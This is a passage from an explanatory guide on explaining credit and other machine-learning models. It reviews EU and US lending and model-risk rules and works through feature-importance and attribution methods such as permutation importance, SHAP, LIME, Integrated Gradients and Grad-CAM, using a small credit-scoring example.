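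This right applies to automated decisions. A lender probably can't avoid it by having an employee sign off on each decision if the employee nearly always follows the score. In a 2023 case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the same court held that producing a score can itself be an automated decision if the lender draws strongly on it.

### Reasons for refusing credit in the United States

When US lenders refuse credit, they must give specific reasons, including the principal ones, under Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act. Saying only that the applicant failed to reach a qualifying score, or that the lender followed its internal policy, is not enough.

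In Circular 2022-03, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau said that lenders could not avoid this duty by using an algorithm too complex for them to explain. The Bureau withdrew the circular in May 2025 but left Regulation B in place, which requires specific reasons and makes no exception for complicated models. In November 2025, the Bureau proposed changes to other parts of the regulation, including its treatment of policies that look neutral but disproportionately harm a protected group. A lender relying on the notice rules in December 2026 should check for later amendments.

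In the credit model example, a lender that chose the principal reasons by their effect on the applicant's score might wrongly list the new account along with the high debt and the missed payment, although the new account made no difference to the decision. The applicant might then wait for the account to get older, apply again, and be declined again for the other two reasons.

### Guidance for US banks

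Bank supervisors are also interested in model risk, the danger that a bank loses money because a model is wrong or staff misuse it. The main US text on this was SR 11-7, a 2011 letter. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* replaced it on 17 April 2026, and two other banking agencies issued the same guidance.

The new guidance doesn't set enforceable standards, and the agencies promise not to criticise a bank for failing to follow it. They can still take action over violations of law, or over unsafe practices that result from poor management of model risk. They expect the guidance to be most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets.

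The guidance excludes generative AI, which produces content such as text, and agentic AI, which carries out tasks with some independence. The agencies consider both too new and fast-moving, and leave each bank to work out suitable controls. They also exclude rule-based software with no statistical, economic or financial theory behind it, so the guidance probably wouldn't cover the single rule that reproduces the credit model's decisions, though it would cover a trained network that made the same decisions.

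Explanations play a small part. The agencies say that when validators check whether a model's design makes sense, interpretability measures or comparisons with other models may be more practical for some models than evaluating the theory. A bank could take that "or" as permission to offer a comparison instead of an explanation. The agencies do call for "effective challenge", meaning critical analysis by independent experts with enough standing to get the model changed. This also applies to bought models. The Federal Reserve accepts that vendors may withhold code, data or methods, but still advises banks to understand the model's design and performance.

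The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, was one of the other agencies. In *Model Risk Management* (2026), the OCC also withdrew its handbook on the subject and its 1997 guidance on examining credit-scoring models. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues had cited the handbook as requiring banks to determine whether a hard-to-evaluate model was explainable enough for its use, so that part of their paper is now out of date. The OCC said the agencies planned to ask for information about how banks use AI, including generative and agentic AI.

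### Whether supervisors should accept less explainable models

Pérez-Cruz and colleagues argue that supervisors should sometimes accept models that fall short of their explainability standards. Under existing guidance, firms have to apply the strictest controls to their riskiest models, and an opaque model in an important role will probably get a high risk rating. As a result, explanations matter most where they are hardest to produce. If supervisors banned these models, banks and insurers might lose tools that help them manage risk and serve customers better. The views in the paper are not necessarily those of the BIS.

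The proposed waiver is fairly narrow. The model would have to perform "unambiguously and significantly better" than simpler ones and miss the explainability standard only to a limited extent. The firm would have to add safeguards, such as frequent tests of whether the outputs remain stable, human oversight, and automatic circuit breakers that stop the model in extreme situations. If a bank uses the model to calculate how much capital it needs, supervisors could restrict the model to certain kinds of exposure or set a stricter minimum for the results.

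The International Association of Insurance Supervisors (IAIS) also leaves room for complex models in its July 2025 guidance, which Pérez-Cruz and colleagues summarise. It wants supervisors to require meaningful explanations, especially where a system has a material effect on consumers or on the insurer's solvency. Insurers have several options:

- Use only simple, explainable systems.
- Use complex systems only to challenge and fine-tune traditional models.
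- Deploy a complex system together with explanation tools such as Shapley values (the basis of SHAP) or LIME, while recognising their limits.
- Choose a simpler model if the risks are high or the tools are not good enough.

If an insurer can't make a highly complex system as explainable as desired, the IAIS wants it to consider adopting and documenting other protections, such as better data management and human oversight. A system that can't provide enough confidence in unfamiliar conditions should fail safely or pass the case to a person.

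The IAIS also wants insurers to tailor explanations to the audience, with more technical information for auditors and supervisors than for policyholders. In one of its examples, a customer learns that driving history had a 40% impact on their premium, vehicle type 30% and location 20%. The explanation is easy to read, but the customer can't tell whether each factor raised or lowered the premium, or what they could do to pay less.

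One reason to be wary of waivers is that the extra accuracy may not exist. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that complex models may not always predict better, and Rudin holds the same view about data in tables. They partly address this by suggesting that developers justify a complex model by comparing it with simpler ones in a variety of scenarios. For the credit model, the comparison would show no benefit from the complexity, since one rule makes all the same decisions.

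More seriously, a model can perform well and still be dangerous, like the pneumonia model. Stability tests probably wouldn't have exposed that model's fault, because a model can make the same mistake consistently. Monitoring might have caught it eventually, but only after the hospital had withdrawn treatment from patients who needed it. Human oversight is also a weak safeguard if the overseers don't know why the model produced an output.

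The safeguards also do little for affected people. A circuit breaker may protect a bank from large losses, but it doesn't tell applicants why they were turned down. A supervisor's waiver wouldn't release the lender from Regulation B or the GDPR.

Requiring an explanation doesn't guarantee a good one. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues list several weaknesses of current explanation methods, including explanations that look plausible but are misleading. A bank that admits it can't fully explain a model, and limits its use accordingly, may be safer than one that relies on a wrong explanation. The case for waiving the requirement seems reasonable for tasks like forecasting losses across a whole portfolio, where no individual is waiting for reasons, but it is much weaker for deciding who gets a loan.

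The lender with the credit model could record its audiences as follows:

| Audience | Decision | Evidence needed | Evidence that would not serve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Whether to change the model | Global and local explanations, plus the weights | The reasons for a single decline |
| Internal validator | Whether the model is fit for this use, and within what limits | A global explanation that the validator can reproduce, and a comparison with the single rule | A few examples that the developer picked |
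| Regulator | Whether the lender meets its legal duties | Documentation of the whole model, and a local explanation of any disputed case | A tick beside "We are confident that they are suitable" |
| Loan officer | Whether to follow or overrule the model in this case | A local explanation, and evidence that such explanations improve officers' decisions | A ranking of features averaged over all applicants |
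| Declined applicant | Whether to correct a record, contest the decision or reapply | The main reasons for their own result, and what would have changed it | The formula, or a list that includes the new account as a reason for the decline |

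## Ranking the inputs that matter most

A new account can rank first or last among the credit model's features, depending on how the lender measures importance. The usual methods all change or remove a feature and measure the effect. They differ in what replaces the feature, which cases they use, and whether they measure the effect on the score, the decision or the model's error. Heuss, de Rijke and Anand (2024) complain in *RankingSHAP* that researchers often leave vague what makes one feature more important than another, which causes confusion when methods disagree. A ranking is therefore not much use to an assessor unless the developer also states how importance was measured.

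### Removing one feature from one case

The simplest local method sets one feature of a case to a baseline value and records the change in the output. The baseline is the reference input for the comparison, and here it is 0 for every feature. The example applicant scores 7. Removing only the high debt (D) lowers the score to 3, a drop of 4, as does removing only the missed payment (M). Removing only the new account (N) lowers it to 4, a drop of 3. So D and M tie for first place, and N comes last.

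These drops add up to 11, although the score is only 7, because the method double-counts the 4 points for having both high debt and a missed payment. The method can also miss points. If a model added 4 points for anyone with high debt, a missed payment, or both, removing one of them from somebody with both would not change the score, so both features would get 0.

A counterfactual check looks at the decision rather than the score, and a declined applicant probably cares more about the decision. For the example applicant, removing either the high debt or the missed payment would lead to approval, but removing the new account wouldn't.

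For a model with many features, software searches for the smallest change that reverses the decision. Sovrano and colleagues warn that the result depends heavily on how the software measures the size of a change and on which features it assumes can change independently. An assessor should check that the suggested changes are possible for a real person.

### Shuffling a feature across many cases

Permutation importance is a global measure, which the statistician Leo Breiman introduced in 2001 for random forests (models that combine many decision trees). The developer:

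1. measures the model's average error on a set of cases
2. shuffles the values of one feature among the cases and leaves everything else alone
3. measures the average error again, without retraining the model
4. subtracts the original error from the new one

The developer then does the same for each of the other features, usually averaging over several shuffles. In symbols, for k cases:

importance of feature j = (1/k) Σ [L(yᵢ, f(xᵢ with feature j shuffled)) − L(yᵢ, f(xᵢ))]

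Here f is the model, xᵢ is the input for case i, yᵢ is the correct answer, and L is the loss, a measure of how wrong an output is. The result measures how much the model's accuracy depends on this feature over these cases.

Suppose the lender has eight applicants, one for each combination of features. The credit model has no repayment data, so the original scores can serve as the correct answers, and the loss can be the squared error. When the lender shuffles D, half the applicants receive a different value on average. Of these, only the half who have missed a payment get a different score. Their scores change by 4, which gives a squared error of 16, so the average error rises by ½ × ½ × 16 = 4. Shuffling M gives the same result. Shuffling N also gives half the applicants a different value, but it changes the score by 3 for all of them, so the average error rises by ½ × 9 = 4.5 and the new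 account now ranks first.

If the lender counted changed decisions instead, D and M would get 25% each and N would get 0. The same shuffles rank the new account first for scores and last for decisions. An assessor should find out which one a ranking measures, especially if the lender wants to use the ranking to explain decisions.

*All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful* (Fisher, Rudin and Dominici, 2018) divides the new error by the original one instead of subtracting. A result of 2 means the error doubles when the developer shuffles the feature, and 1 means the model doesn't rely on it. This ratio can't be calculated for the eight applicants, because their original error is zero. The result can fall below 1 if the model treats a feature as a sign of high risk when it is really a sign of low risk, because shuffled values then cause less error than the true ones.

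### Leaving a feature out and retraining

A developer can also train a new model without a feature and compare its error with the original model's. The difference shows how much accuracy the developer would lose by no longer collecting that feature. Fisher and colleagues point out that this result depends on two models, so it doesn't measure how much either one relies on the feature.

For the eight applicants, the best model without D would predict 2M + 3N, because half the people with a missed payment have 4 extra points and the other half have none. The prediction is off by 2 for everyone with a missed payment, so the average squared error is ½ × 4 = 2. Leaving out M gives the same error. Without N, the best model would be off by 1.5 for every applicant, giving an average squared error of 2.25.

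These are exactly half the permutation results, as expected from a proof in *Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations* (Borgonovo, Cappelli and colleagues, 2026). When a model predicts perfectly, its features are independent and the loss is squared error, permutation importance is twice the variance that remains in the output once all the other features are fixed. That remaining variance is the error the best retrained model can't avoid, so the two methods must give the same ranking under these conditions. Their rankings can differ when features are correlated, as a later example shows.

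Retraining is more expensive, since the developer needs a new model for each feature. Random differences between training runs can also hide small effects.

### Shapley values and SHAP

Removing one feature at a time double-counted the 4 points from high debt and the missed payment. Shapley values avoid this by dividing the points between the two. They come from game theory, where they are used to divide what a group of players earns by cooperating.

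To calculate them, start with the baseline and switch the features to the applicant's values one at a time. Record how much each switch changes the score, repeat this for every possible order, and average the results. With an all-zero baseline, the example applicant's six orders look like this:

| Order | D adds | M adds | N adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| D, M, N | 0 | 4 | 3 |
| D, N, M | 0 | 4 | 3 |
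| M, D, N | 4 | 0 | 3 |
| M, N, D | 4 | 0 | 3 |
| N, D, M | 0 | 4 | 3 |
| N, M, D | 4 | 0 | 3 |
| Average | 2 | 2 | 3 |

Whichever of D and M comes later gets all 4 points, so each gets 2 on average. The new account now ranks first, although it ranked last when the lender removed one feature at a time.

The general formula, for p features, is:

φᵢ = Σ [|S|! (p − |S| − 1)! / p!] × [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)]

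The sum covers every set S of features that doesn't include feature i, and |S| is the number of features in the set. v(S) is the output when only the features in S have the applicant's values. The fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the features in S come before i.

Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, introduced SHAP, which applies Shapley values to machine-learning models. They consider methods that give each feature a number and add the numbers up, and they show that only Shapley values have all three of these properties:

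- Local accuracy: the attributions and the baseline output add up to the model's output. For the example applicant, 0 + 2 + 2 + 3 = 7.
- Missingness: a feature that is absent from the case gets 0.
- Consistency: if the developer changes the model so that a feature adds at least as much as before, whatever the other features are, its attribution doesn't fall.

*Mathematically rigorous proofs for Shapley explanations* (2025) works through the uniqueness claim formally. The claim holds for a given rule about what the model receives in place of an absent feature. But the three properties don't determine that rule, so the developer still has to choose a baseline, and the choice makes a large difference:

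| Baseline | Baseline score | D | M | N |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Someone with none of the three features | 0 | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| An approved applicant with only a missed payment | 0 | 4 | 0 | 3 |
| The average of all eight applicants | 2.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 |

Each row adds up to 7, and each is a correct answer to a different question. The second row compares the declined applicant with someone who had also missed a payment and was approved. The missed payment can't explain the difference between them, so it is scored zero. A lender wanting to play down a feature could choose a baseline that shares it, so an assessor should ask for the baseline and the reason for choosing it.

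Developers often use a set of real cases, called background data, and average over them as in the bottom row. Heuss and colleagues write that this set should ideally be a good summary of the data. The explanation shows how a case differs from an approval if the background data contain only approved applicants, or from the average if they contain everyone.

All three rows explain the score. To explain the decision instead, the lender can code the model's output as 1 for a decline and 0 for an approval. With the all-zero baseline, D and M then get ½ each and N gets 0, which fits the counterfactual check.

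The computation needed for exact Shapley values grows quickly, because the number of feature sets doubles with each extra feature. Three features form eight sets, and 30 form more than a billion. Most software therefore approximates the values, and an assessor should ask how it does so.

### LIME

*Why Should I Trust You?* (2016) introduced LIME, which imitates the model around one case. The software creates many altered versions of the case and records the model's output for each. It then fits a simple formula to these results, usually a weighted sum, and gives more weight to versions that are closer to the original. The weights in the formula are the explanation. Lundberg and Lee write the procedure as choosing the simple model g that minimises

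L(f, g, π) + Ω(g)

where L is the mismatch between g and the real model f, π sets how much each altered version counts, and Ω is a penalty for complexity.

LIME finds the simple formula that best matches the model around a given case, so the result depends on how far "around" extends. Suppose the lender uses a basic version with no complexity penalty and counts only the example applicant and the three people who differ from them in one feature. The formula 4D + 4M + 3N − 4 fits these four cases perfectly, and N has the smallest weight. If all eight possible applicants count equally, the best fit is 2D + 2M + 3N − 1, and N has the largest weight. That formula also gives the example applicant 6 points instead of 7.

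Real data usually has too many possible variations to try them all, so LIME takes a random sample. *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) shows that LIME has several sources of uncertainty. A developer who uses it should therefore state the neighbourhood and run LIME several times with different random seeds.

LIME and SHAP are closely related. Lundberg and Lee found weights that make LIME's regression produce Shapley values, and called this version Kernel SHAP. For the credit model, the formula must match the baseline and the full case exactly, and the other six combinations count equally. The fitted formula then gives the three inputs weights of 2, 2 and 3. Lundberg and Lee criticise LIME for usually setting the regression weights by a rule of thumb, which can break local accuracy, as happened with the score of 6.

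### The direction of an effect

Permutation importance doesn't show whether a feature raises or lowers the output. If a new account took 3 points off the score instead of adding them, N's importance would still be 4.5.

A list of the most important features also doesn't show how the model uses them. Heuss and colleagues imagine two models that rank job candidates and use the university each person attended. One model uses it to adjust for different grading schemes, while the other discriminates against one university's graduates and favours another's. The list would probably look the same for both models.

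A partial-dependence curve fills in some of this detail. The developer sets a feature to one value for every case, averages the model's outputs, and repeats this for other values:

PDⱼ(v) = (1/k) Σ f(xᵢ with feature j set to v)

High debt adds 4 points to the scores of applicants who have missed a payment and nothing to the scores of the others. The average score for the eight applicants therefore rises by 2, from 1.5 if nobody has high debt to 3.5 if everybody does, although no single applicant's score rises by 2. Individual conditional expectation (ICE) plots show this difference by drawing a separate curve for each case. A developer who submits only the average curve could unintentionally hide an interaction from the assessor.

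### Correlated features and impossible combinations

Suppose at this lender, everyone with high debt has missed a payment, and nobody else has. Only four of the eight combinations now occur. Assume they are equally common. Ordinary permutation still gives D an importance of 4, because shuffling creates applicants who have missed a payment but don't have high debt, and the formula gives them a lower score.

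Conditional permutation avoids creating these people. The lender swaps debt values only between applicants who have the same values for the other features. Everyone with a missed payment has high debt, so the swaps change nothing, and D gets 0.

Both results are correct. The 4 means that the formula uses debt, and the 0 means that debt adds no information beyond the other features. Retraining without D would also add no error, because 4M + 3N gives every applicant the right score. M gets 0 too, for the same reason. But if the lender deleted both, even the best model would be off by 2 for every applicant, for an average squared error of 4.

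Impossible combinations of inputs cause more trouble in trained models, which have had no examples of them to learn from. *Please Stop Permuting Features* (Hooker and Mentch, 2019) mentions a model that uses sex and pregnancy. Shuffling the pregnancy values would test the model on pregnant men as often as on pregnant women. Borgonovo and colleagues add the examples of retired children and people who finished high school before they were born.

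Hooker and Mentch tested permutation importance on simulated data in which they knew how much each of ten features contributed. Five contributed equally, and two of those five had a correlation of 0.9 with each other. With 2,000 cases, permutation importance ranked the correlated pair above the other three in both random forests and neural networks, and often above a feature with a 20% larger effect. The ranking stayed correct for linear models because they apply the same weights everywhere, even far from the data.

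Hooker and Mentch recommend removing features and retraining, or using conditional permutation. Fisher and colleagues match cases that have the same values for the other features, which works best when there are few features and each has few possible values. Matching is easy for the credit model, but a dataset with exact incomes and ages may have almost no matches.

Borgonovo and colleagues propose a method that doesn't need matches. It converts each feature to a bell-curve scale, predicts the feature from the others, and shuffles only the part the prediction missed. It then converts the results back, so the new values stay within the range of the real ones. They prove that the new cases follow the same distribution as the originals if a Gaussian copula correctly describes how the features depend on each other. Real credit data may not meet that condition.

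SHAP has a similar problem. Lundberg and Lee define it using the average output for cases that share the known features, but this average is hard to calculate, so many versions treat the features as independent and can also create impossible applicants.

Following the original definition more closely has its own disadvantage. Suppose the lender's model were 4M, and half of its applicants had both high debt and a missed payment while the other half had neither. The average score would be 2, and an applicant with both features would score 4. The original definition gives D and M 1 point each, because knowing about the debt is enough to predict the score, even though debt isn't in the formula. The version that assumes independence gives M both points, so it is the better choice for an assessor who wants to know which inputs the model uses.

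### Whether Shapley values credit irrelevant features

In several 2023 papers, Huang and Marques-Silva argued that even exact Shapley values can mislead people about which features matter. *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) calls a feature relevant if it appears in at least one rule that guarantees the output but would no longer do so if any part of the rule were removed, and irrelevant otherwise.

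In the credit model, for example, the lender approves an applicant with high debt but no missed payment. "No missed payment" is enough to guarantee approval, and no other irreducible rule applies, so the high debt is irrelevant. If a decline counts as 1 and the baseline is the average over the eight applicants, the missed-payment feature gets a Shapley value of −3/8, and high debt gets +1/8 even though it is irrelevant.

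Larger examples are more worrying. *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) shows that a relevant feature can have a Shapley value of 0 while an irrelevant feature has a nonzero one. In a decision tree in *Explainability is NOT a Game* (2023), the irrelevant feature has the largest absolute Shapley value.

One reply is that Shapley values and relevance measure different things. The +1/8 in the small example is meaningful because the lender declines one in four of the eight applicants, but one in two of those with high debt. Someone who learned about this applicant's debt before the payment record would have good reason to expect a decline.

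*Refutation of Shapley Values for XAI* (2023) rejects this defence, because features essential to an output can get a value of 0, while features irrelevant to explaining it can get the highest value. In such cases, people who use SHAP to find out what led to a decision would focus on the wrong features. Sovrano and colleagues, by contrast, give exact SHAP values 5 out of 5 for including only features that influence the output. That score is based on their reading of the literature and is meaningful only relative to their scores for other methods, so it isn't evidence against the counterexamples.

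The critics are right about using SHAP to list the reasons for a decision, where including an irrelevant feature is clearly an error. Their case against using it to summarise a model's general behaviour is weaker. They prove that misleading cases exist, but *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* leaves open how common they are. A lender can reduce the risk by running a counterfactual check on each reason before sending it. The check should test combinations of features as well as single ones. For example, if the absence of either high debt or a missed payment is enough to guarantee approval, an applicant with neither would still be approved after adding just one.

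### Equally accurate models with different rankings

Suppose again that half of the lender's applicants have both high debt (D) and missed payments (M), and the rest have neither. The formulas 4D + 3N and 4M + 3N then give every applicant the same score as the original network. But ordinary permutation gives D an importance of 8 in the first formula, 0 in the second and 4 in the network. A developer who happened to train the second formula would report that debt doesn't matter.

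Models that predict almost equally well can rely on different features. Statisticians call this the Rashomon effect, after Akira Kurosawa's film in which four witnesses give different accounts of the same event. Fisher and colleagues find the lowest and highest importance that a feature has in any model of a chosen type that predicts almost as well as the best. If even the lowest value is large, every good model of that type relies heavily on the feature. If the highest value is small, developers can drop the feature with little loss of accuracy.

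This can help an assessor who has a system's outputs but can't see inside it. Fisher and colleagues studied COMPAS, a commercial tool that predicts whether defendants will reoffend, using the scores of 3,373 people in Broward County, Florida. They looked at models that imitated those scores well and concluded that race, sex and possible stand-ins for them were probably not the main factors. Their conclusion depends on at least one of those models relying on these features as much as COMPAS did. Calculating the range for neural networks was still an unsolved problem when they wrote.

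*Variable Importance Clouds* (2019) aims to give a fuller account by recording the importance of every feature in each good model. A developer can then see, for example, whether models that rely less on debt rely more on missed payments. *The Rashomon Importance Distribution* (2023) reports that existing measures of this kind were unstable and proposes an alternative. *VAR* (2025) still warns that analyzing a single model can be misleading.

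Retraining one type of model is a simpler test. In *SHAP Stability in Credit Risk Management*, Lin and Wang (2025) trained 100 models to predict default from the records of 30,000 credit card accounts in Taiwan, changing only the random seed. The models used XGBoost, a method that combines many decision trees, and performed almost equally well. Their AUROC scores, which measure how well a model separates defaulters from everyone else, ranged only from 0.774 to 0.781.

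Lin and Wang then ranked 79 features in each model by adding up their absolute SHAP values over all the accounts. The top and bottom of the ranking were stable. The credit limit came first in 96 models and second in the other four, and an indicator for an eight-month payment delay in April came last in all 100. Features in the middle varied much more. An indicator for whether the customer had used revolving credit in August had 25 different ranks, from 15th to 61st.

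The overall agreement between the rankings was 0.9775 on a scale from 0 to 1 (Kendall's W), but individual features can still change rank a lot when overall agreement is this high. The amount the customer paid in August had the fifth-best average rank, yet it was in the top five in only 51 of the 100 models. A lender that always reported the top five features would have included it about half the time, depending on the random seed.

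Lin and Wang advise extra scrutiny before lenders use such unstable features to explain decisions to customers. They acknowledge that their study covers only one dataset and one type of model, without tuning. Because it measured global rankings, it doesn't show how often the reasons for an individual decline would change. A lender could test that by retraining its model several times and comparing the reasons for the same applicants.

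### Why a ranking doesn't show causes

All these methods change the model's inputs and measure how its output changes. They can show that removing a missed payment from the record lowers the score, but not whether preventing the missed payment would have made the person more likely to repay. Losing a job might cause someone to miss a payment and later default, in which case the missed payment would help predict the default without causing it.

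Fisher and colleagues show that permutation importance has a causal meaning for a yes/no feature when three conditions hold. The model must give the true average outcome for each combination of features. No hidden factor, like the job loss, can influence both the feature and the outcome. Among people who are alike in their other features, some must have the feature and some must not. The lender whose applicants always have both high debt and a missed payment, or neither, fails this last condition. Even when all three hold, the formula uses squared effects, so it doesn't show whether the feature helps or harms.

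No ranking method can check these conditions, because they are partly about things that aren't in the data. In the Taiwanese study, for example, the top feature was credit limit. Banks presumably give higher limits to customers they already trust, so the limit may predict default because it reflects the bank's earlier judgement. The ranking can't distinguish that from a direct effect of the limit on repayment. To find out, a bank would need an experiment, such as randomly varying the limits of similar customers, or a causal analysis with assumptions that others can examine.

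## Highlighting the parts of an image or text that mattered

A feature ranking makes sense for a loan model because high debt means the same thing for every applicant. But the top left pixel may show sky in one photograph and a face in the next, so its average importance over many photographs means very little. Developers therefore usually explain images and texts one case at a time, by computing an attribution for each pixel or word and drawing the results on the input as a heatmap. Different ways of computing the attributions can produce quite different heatmaps for the same image.

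### Plain gradients

A gradient is a slope. It gives the rate at which an output changes when one input changes very slightly and the others stay the same. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, used gradients to make heatmaps for a network that sorted photographs into 1,000 classes. The developer:

1. runs the image through the network and picks a class to explain, usually the one with the highest score
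2. works backwards through the layers to get the gradient of that score for every pixel value
3. drops the minus signs and, in a colour image, keeps the largest of each pixel's red, green and blue gradients
4. draws the results as brightness

The reasoning is that for images very close to a given image, the network behaves roughly like a weighted sum whose weights are the gradients.

For the example applicant (D = M = N = 1), the gradients are 8 for high debt, 8 for the missed payment and 3 for the new account. Raising D from 1 to 1.01 would add 0.08 to the score. No applicant can have a debt value of 1.01, but the gradients depend on the scores the formula gives for such values. The alternative network, with 4·max(0, D + M − 1), gives applicants the same scores but has gradients of 4, 4 and 3 for this applicant.

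Gradients aren't shares of the score either. They add up to 19 here, and the score is 7.

Gradient maps of photographs tend to look speckled. In *SmoothGrad*, Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017) found that a pixel's gradient can change sharply between two images that look identical to a person. This suggests that much of the speckling is meaningless, though they note that it might accurately reflect how the network works. To reduce the speckling, they add random noise to many copies of the image, make a map for each copy, and average the maps. They found that noise of 10% to 20% of the range of pixel values usually worked well, and that going beyond 50 copies made little visible difference.

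### Integrated Gradients

A gradient can be zero even for an input that matters a great deal. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) gives the example of f(x) = 1 − max(0, 1 − x). The output rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1, then stays flat, so the gradient at x = 2 is 0 even though raising x from 0 to 2 changed the output. This problem, called saturation, is common in image networks, which may reach full confidence in a class long before the image reaches full intensity.

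Integrated Gradients avoids it by starting from a baseline, such as a black image, and changing it into the real input in small steps. The developer averages each input's gradient over the steps, then multiplies the average by the difference between the input's real value and its baseline value:

IGᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα

Here x is the input, x′ is the baseline, F is the model's output, and α runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the input.

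For the example applicant and an all-zero baseline, D, M and N all equal α along the path. The first neuron becomes active once 2α exceeds 1.5, so D and M each have a gradient of 0 for the first three quarters of the path and 8 for the last quarter, which averages 8 × ¼ = 2. The gradient for N is 3 throughout. The attributions are therefore 2, 2 and 3, which match the Shapley values for this baseline and add up to the score of 7.

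The exact attributions always add up to the difference between the model's outputs for the input and the baseline, which gives an assessor a simple check. Software approximates them with a limited number of steps, and too few can make the total wrong. With ten equal steps, the first neuron is active at three of them (α = 0.8, 0.9 and 1), so D and M get 2.4 each and the total is 7.8. With 20 steps, the total is exactly 7. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 steps usually brought the total within 5%, although a translation model needed 100 to 1,000.

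### Grad-CAM

Many image models are convolutional networks, which slide small filters across the image. Each filter produces a feature map, a grid of numbers showing how strongly a certain pattern appears in each place. Grad-CAM, which Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016) introduced, makes a heatmap from the feature maps in the last convolutional layer instead of going back to the pixels. The developer:

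1. computes the gradient of the class score for every cell of every feature map
2. averages the gradients within each map, which gives one weight per map
3. multiplies each map by its weight and adds the maps together
4. sets negative totals to zero and stretches the grid over the image

In symbols, for feature maps Aᵏ with Z cells each and a class score y:

weight wₖ = (1/Z) Σ ∂y/∂Aᵏᵢⱼ

heatmap = max(0, Σ wₖAᵏ)

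The result is coarse because the networks that Selvaraju and colleagues used have a final grid of 14 by 14 cells. In an image 224 pixels wide, each cell covers a square of 16 by 16 pixels, so a radiologist couldn't tell which edge of a small lesion mattered.

The last step also hides evidence against the class. Suppose two maps have weights of 2 and −1, and their values in one cell are 1 and 3. The total is 2 − 3 = −1, which Grad-CAM changes to 0, so the cell looks the same as one where neither filter responded. Selvaraju and colleagues reverse the signs of the weights to get a second heatmap of the regions that count against a class, which an assessor may also want to see.

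### Covering up regions

Occlusion shows which parts of an image mattered by covering them and measuring how the output changes, so it needs no gradients. *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (2013) describes sliding a grey square over a photograph and recording the probability of the correct class at each position. In a picture of a Pomeranian with a ball, the probability fell sharply when the square covered the dog's face, and the network's answer changed to "tennis ball".

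This method is easy to explain to a non-specialist, and it tests what the output depends on. The same paper shows why this test is better than looking for strong activity inside the network. In a photograph of a car, the strongest feature map in the top convolutional layer responded to text on the car, but the output depended most on the wheel.

Occlusion is slow, because the network has to process the image again for every position of the square. The result also depends on the square's size and colour, and a grey patch may be unlike anything in the training data. Selvaraju and colleagues still treated occlusion as the reference when they tested Grad-CAM on 2,510 images. The two methods' rankings of image regions had a weak correlation of 0.254, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no relation. Three earlier methods scored lower, between 0.168 and 0.220.

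### Marking words in a text

A language model turns each word, or piece of a word, into a list of numbers called an embedding. Developers can apply Integrated Gradients to those numbers, add up the attributions for each word, and colour the word by its total. Sundararajan and colleagues used red for words that raised the output, blue for words that lowered it, and grey for words near zero. Their baseline was a list of zeros, which doesn't correspond to any real word. They defend this choice by arguing that training tends to give unimportant words embeddings close to zero.

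One test of this method used a model that predicts what kind of answer a question calls for. The highlighting mostly fell where a person would expect, such as on "how many" in questions that need a number. For a translation model, each output word needs its own highlighting of the source text. When the model translated "good morning" into German, the highlighting for "Morgen" fell mostly on "morning".

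Developers can also delete a word and record how the output changes. Deletion has a weakness with phrases like "not bad", because removing "not" reverses the meaning. The recorded change is accurate, but colouring the two words separately wouldn't show a reader that they work as a pair. Sundararajan and colleagues acknowledge that their method doesn't show interactions. The attributions of 2 each for debt and the missed payment also don't show that each is harmless alone.

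### The dispute over attention weights

Many text models calculate attention weights, which are positive numbers that add up to 1. The model multiplies the numbers representing each word by the word's weight and adds up the results. Colouring the words by these weights is easy because the model has already computed them, but the result may not explain the model's output.

In *Attention is not Explanation* (2019), Jain and Wallace argued against treating attention weights as explanations of a model's output. In the text models they tested, the weights often agreed poorly with gradients and with the effect of leaving words out. Jain and Wallace could also often replace the weights with very different ones and get almost the same output.

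For example, suppose a model takes a weighted average of two numbers, 0.1 for "the" and 5 for "refund", with weights of 0.9 and 0.1. Then "the" contributes 0.09 and "refund" contributes 0.5, although "the" has nine times the weight. If both numbers were 2, the average would be 2 whatever the weights were.

Wiegreffe and Pinter objected in *Attention is not not Explanation* (2019) that a model learns its attention weights together with its other parameters, so replacing the weights afterwards is weak evidence about the trained model. They trained whole models to make similar predictions with different attention weights, and found that the new weights were less useful than the originals for guiding a simpler model. They also argued that a second explanation doesn't make the first one wrong.

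Sundararajan and colleagues had already raised a different problem, that attention maps don't show all the ways a word can influence the output. The recurrent networks of the time read a text word by word and carried information forward, so a word could affect the output without going through attention.

The two sides partly disagree about what counts as an explanation. Attention weights describe one step of the calculation and may be a good clue to the rest. But a checklist question about which words led to an output concerns the whole calculation. A developer who answers it with attention weights should also show that deleting the highly weighted words changes the output more than deleting other words.

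### What a blank region means

A second applicant has high debt and a new account but no missed payment (D = 1, M = 0, N = 1). The score is 3, so the lender approves the loan. The first neuron is inactive, so the gradients for D, M and N are 0, 0 and 3. A heatmap would highlight the new account and leave the missed-payment feature blank. But adding a missed payment would raise the score to 7, and the lender would refuse the loan.

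A model can rely on a region that the highlighting leaves blank. For example, when a model classes a chest X-ray as healthy, its output may depend heavily on the absence of a shadow in a particular part of the lung, but the highlighting could still leave that part blank.

Switching to another method doesn't necessarily help:

| Method, second applicant | D | M | N |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradients | 0 | 0 | 3 |
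| Setting each feature to 0 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| Integrated Gradients, all-zero baseline | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| Integrated Gradients, first applicant as baseline | 0 | −4 | 0 |
| Integrated Gradients, averaged over all eight applicants as baselines | 0 | −1 | 1.5 |

The missed-payment feature appears only when the comparison includes someone with both high debt and a missed payment. The −4 means that this applicant's clean payment record accounts for the whole difference between scores of 7 and 3.

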